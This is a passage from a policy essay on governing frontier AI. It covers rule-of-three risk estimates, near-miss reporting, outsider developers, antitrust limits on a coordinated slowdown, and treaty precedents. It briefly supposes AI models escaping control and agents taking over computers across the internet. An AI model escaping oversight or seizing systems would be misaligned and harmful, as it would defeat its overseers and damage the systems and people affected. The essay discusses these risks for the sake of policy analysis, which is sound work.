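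Wilkinson and colleagues expect AI to follow the same course, so they want governments to prepare for a crisis now. Diplomats would draft treaties that countries could adopt quickly, and national AI safety institutes would receive formal duties in an emergency. This advice is sensible for a crisis that leaves governments able to respond, but it offers little protection if the first failure is irreversible. They also warn that although a crisis often produces rules, those rules are not reliably good.

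A clean record is weak evidence of safety when only a few companies have been operating for a few years. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, an observer can be 95% confident only that its chance in each trial is below about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). Six developers that have each worked for five years without a catastrophe have 30 developer-years between them, so each developer's yearly risk could still be as high as about 3/30, or 10%.

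The risk may be far below 10%, since a risk close to zero would produce the same record. The record can rule out very little, though. If each developer had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, 30 developer-years would still pass without one more than half the time. But over the next ten years, six such developers would have about a 70% chance of causing at least one. To show that each developer's risk was below 1% a year, six developers would need 50 years without a catastrophe. Even that assumes the risk stays constant, whereas a safe year with one generation of models is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

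An industry can learn much sooner from near misses. Suppose developers report ten serious escapes by AI models a year, and one escape in 200 would turn into a catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then about 5%, and the industry can find this out without suffering one. But the reports give only the number of escapes, and the one-in-200 figure remains a guess until researchers understand how an escape could become a catastrophe.

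The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that a near miss can also change what companies want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave it as one of his two main reasons for seeking slower progress; the other was AI's growing role in building its own successors. The break-in did minimal damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had been its own. His forecast is a personal judgment, but OpenAI's pauses, the White House accord and the coalition's letter to the Senate also came after the break-in.

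Near-miss reporting helps less with dangers that give no warning. Someone who uses an AI model to design a pathogen has good reason to avoid a first attempt that others would notice. Common failures can also differ from catastrophic ones. At American chemical plants, a good record on everyday injuries was only weakly related to the number of major accidents.

### The company that stays outside

Whether one non-member can make a code ineffective depends on how the harm would happen. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is roughly 10%. If nine join a code that cuts each member's risk by nine-tenths, the total falls to about 2%. The code is therefore well worth having, even though the developer that stayed out accounts for more than half of the remaining risk.

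A code that covers only part of a market does much less against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose a supplier outside it. If nine out of ten DNA suppliers refuse a dangerous order, the attacker can buy from the tenth, so a code that covers 90% of the market can leave most of the danger in place. The refusals may delay the attacker, and may alert the police if suppliers report them. A code may even make things worse if customers and engineers leave its members for a company that promises fewer delays.

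A developer outside the code still needs scarce inputs, and whoever controls them can set conditions. Felstead notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC has a near monopoly on advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML has an even tighter hold on a type of machine essential for making them. If developers needed a safety certificate to buy these chips, it would be very difficult for them to stay outside the code, just as it is very difficult for a company to sell domain names without ICANN. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three chip-related bills as part of his answer to competition from China.

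Controlling scarce inputs is the best reply to the problem of the outsider, though it has gaps. Nobody can take back all the chips already sold, and running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training it. Companies would also risk an antitrust case if they agreed to cut off a rival. The most effective controls would therefore have to come from governments, so this reply supports public rules more than voluntary ones.

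### Speed and expertise

Private bodies can most plausibly claim an advantage over government where technology changes quickly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes his complaint that "policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly", although he was arguing for compulsory testing. Recent events support him on speed. He proposed giving evaluators access in September, and about a month later Anthropic announced that METR's evaluators had it, while Congress still had no agreed bill. But a private body moves quickly only when its members want it to, as the oil industry's long defence of its voluntary drilling standard showed.

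Governments can also act quickly when they already have the necessary powers. The export controls of June 2026 kept two of Anthropic's models out of service for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and officials made OpenAI divide the release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers. Fast decisions based on broad powers can be bad, but passing a new law takes longer than using an existing one. The episode suggests that Congress should grant narrow emergency powers before they are needed.

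The argument from expertise is stronger, because only a developer's staff and invited evaluators can see how an unreleased model behaves. But companies do not always act on what their experts know. OpenAI, for example, reportedly neglected its staff's security warnings. Embedded evaluators could pass such knowledge to a regulator without giving the industry the final decision.

Governments also have serious weaknesses. The nuclear regulator accepted the industry's mistaken assumption about leaks at Davis-Besse, and the White House has kept its framework for testing AI models secret. Amodei wants government to be able to block dangerous models, but only through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects disputed judgments even with such a process, because the science of measuring these risks is immature. He still prefers government to decide, since he doesn't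 trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

The capped-liability example supports Lifland here. An ill-informed official may be too strict or too lenient, but a company that would bear only a tenth of the damage has a consistent reason to be too lenient. Officials determined to beat China could share that bias, so it also matters who the regulator answers to.

### Agreeing to slow down

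Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among AI developers that progress may soon need to slow, but that no company can slow down alone. In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asking the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

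Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown and were not asking for one immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which was easier than committing to stop.

In his September essay, Amodei went further by committing Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators and asking governments to require the same of its competitors. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree next on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, before their governments tried to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

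The main legal obstacle in the United States is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts normally condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output without examining their benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to delay new models could look like a restriction on output.

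Felstead applies this law to a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it, and other developers would pause similar work until they had adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange these pauses.

| Arrangement | Why the other developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
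| Voluntary pause | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because they have made no agreement |
| Contract | They have promised one another | Considerable; a court might condemn it outright |
| Shared auditor | Each has promised the same outside auditor | Uncertain; independent tests could help persuade a court to weigh the benefits |
| Legal requirement | The law orders them to | None |

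Two days after Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. A day later, the company's policy chief said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued the three companies and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, alleging an illegal agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

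The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. It claims that consumers would be harmed because slower progress would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The consumers still have to prove that the companies agreed to a slowdown, because calling for one is not enough. But private plaintiffs can seek triple damages, so a developer has reason to be cautious even if the government approves of its plans.

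AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. According to a Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration accused them of trying to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, likewise call the request "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown could save the leading companies money and protect their position. The danger may still be real, because a company can gain from a rule that the public also needs.

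Antitrust specialists seem to prefer guidance to a formal exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes a panel of unnamed experts, most of whom opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. The Justice Department could, for example, tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. The panel was small and assembled by a business lobby, but its advice is practical. Guidance could reduce the legal risk of joint testing and information-sharing, though it would not stop a private lawsuit.

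A legal requirement has clear advantages over an agreement or an exemption for a long pause. It would remove the antitrust problem and bind companies that refused to join. A public agency could also decide when work should resume, so the leading companies could not extend the pause to suit themselves. The voluntary pause before Asilomar was short, and the laboratories had much less money at stake than companies would now.

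### How much time a slowdown would buy

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. In his November essay, he proposes an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the period substantially.

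Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version by itself. Lifland estimates that if it kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, the same two milestones would arrive about two and four weeks later. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed a training run. The run started six weeks late, but in Lifland's model this delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. He suspects that this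 estimate is slightly too low.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He thinks the driver should stop. He assumes that the edge is close, which is part of what the two sides dispute. But the offer also looks small by Amodei's own figures. If researchers need another year or two, the initial waiting period would provide only a fraction of that time, and most of the rest would have to come from longer waits or government decisions to block particular models.

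### Slowing down across borders

Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland would instead use a pause to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If China seemed determined to continue, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. This plan depends on the United States knowing whether the talks have failed before it loses that lead.

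In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that a binding agreement was close to impossible without a crisis. The United States sees no reason to limit its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that expose confidential models and training methods. By that autumn, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both governments learn from near misses, but it would not limit what either country builds.

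Earlier treaties suggest what a stronger agreement would need. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system that could expose the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked much better. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Relatively few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were available, and scientists could detect illegal production by measuring the air.

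AI has only some of these advantages. Inspectors could count advanced chips and look for large data centres, but they would find it harder to tell whether a data centre was serving customers or training a dangerous model. There is also no obvious substitute for a more capable model, so a country would give up more by complying. These difficulties are a reason to begin work on verification early. National rules could still help, because an American law could reduce the danger from American developers.

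### Where the kinds of evidence agree and clash

Economic theory, the case histories and the AI companies' record all indicate that voluntary restraint is least reliable when it is expensive and competitors do not hold back too. The capped-liability example shows that a company may underspend on safety even without competitors. Theory and history also indicate that outside authority helps, but neither shows that a regulator could recognise an unprecedented danger in time.

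The evidence is more mixed on whether voluntary schemes lead to laws or delay them. The DNA suppliers' code gave officials a procedure to copy, and American states built laws around AI developers' own safety frameworks. But the oil industry used its voluntary standard for years to argue against compulsory rules. Commercial interest may explain much of the difference. Careful DNA suppliers were losing business to cheaper rivals and wanted a law that applied to everyone, while oil companies mostly expected a law to add to their costs.

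Practical tests apply to catastrophic risk better than statistical studies do, because they can be used to examine a safeguard before anyone gets hurt. The researchers who placed dangerous orders with DNA suppliers could see that the safeguard had failed without knowing the yearly chance of an attack. Such a test can expose a weak safeguard, but passing it proves less, since an attacker may try something the testers did not think of.
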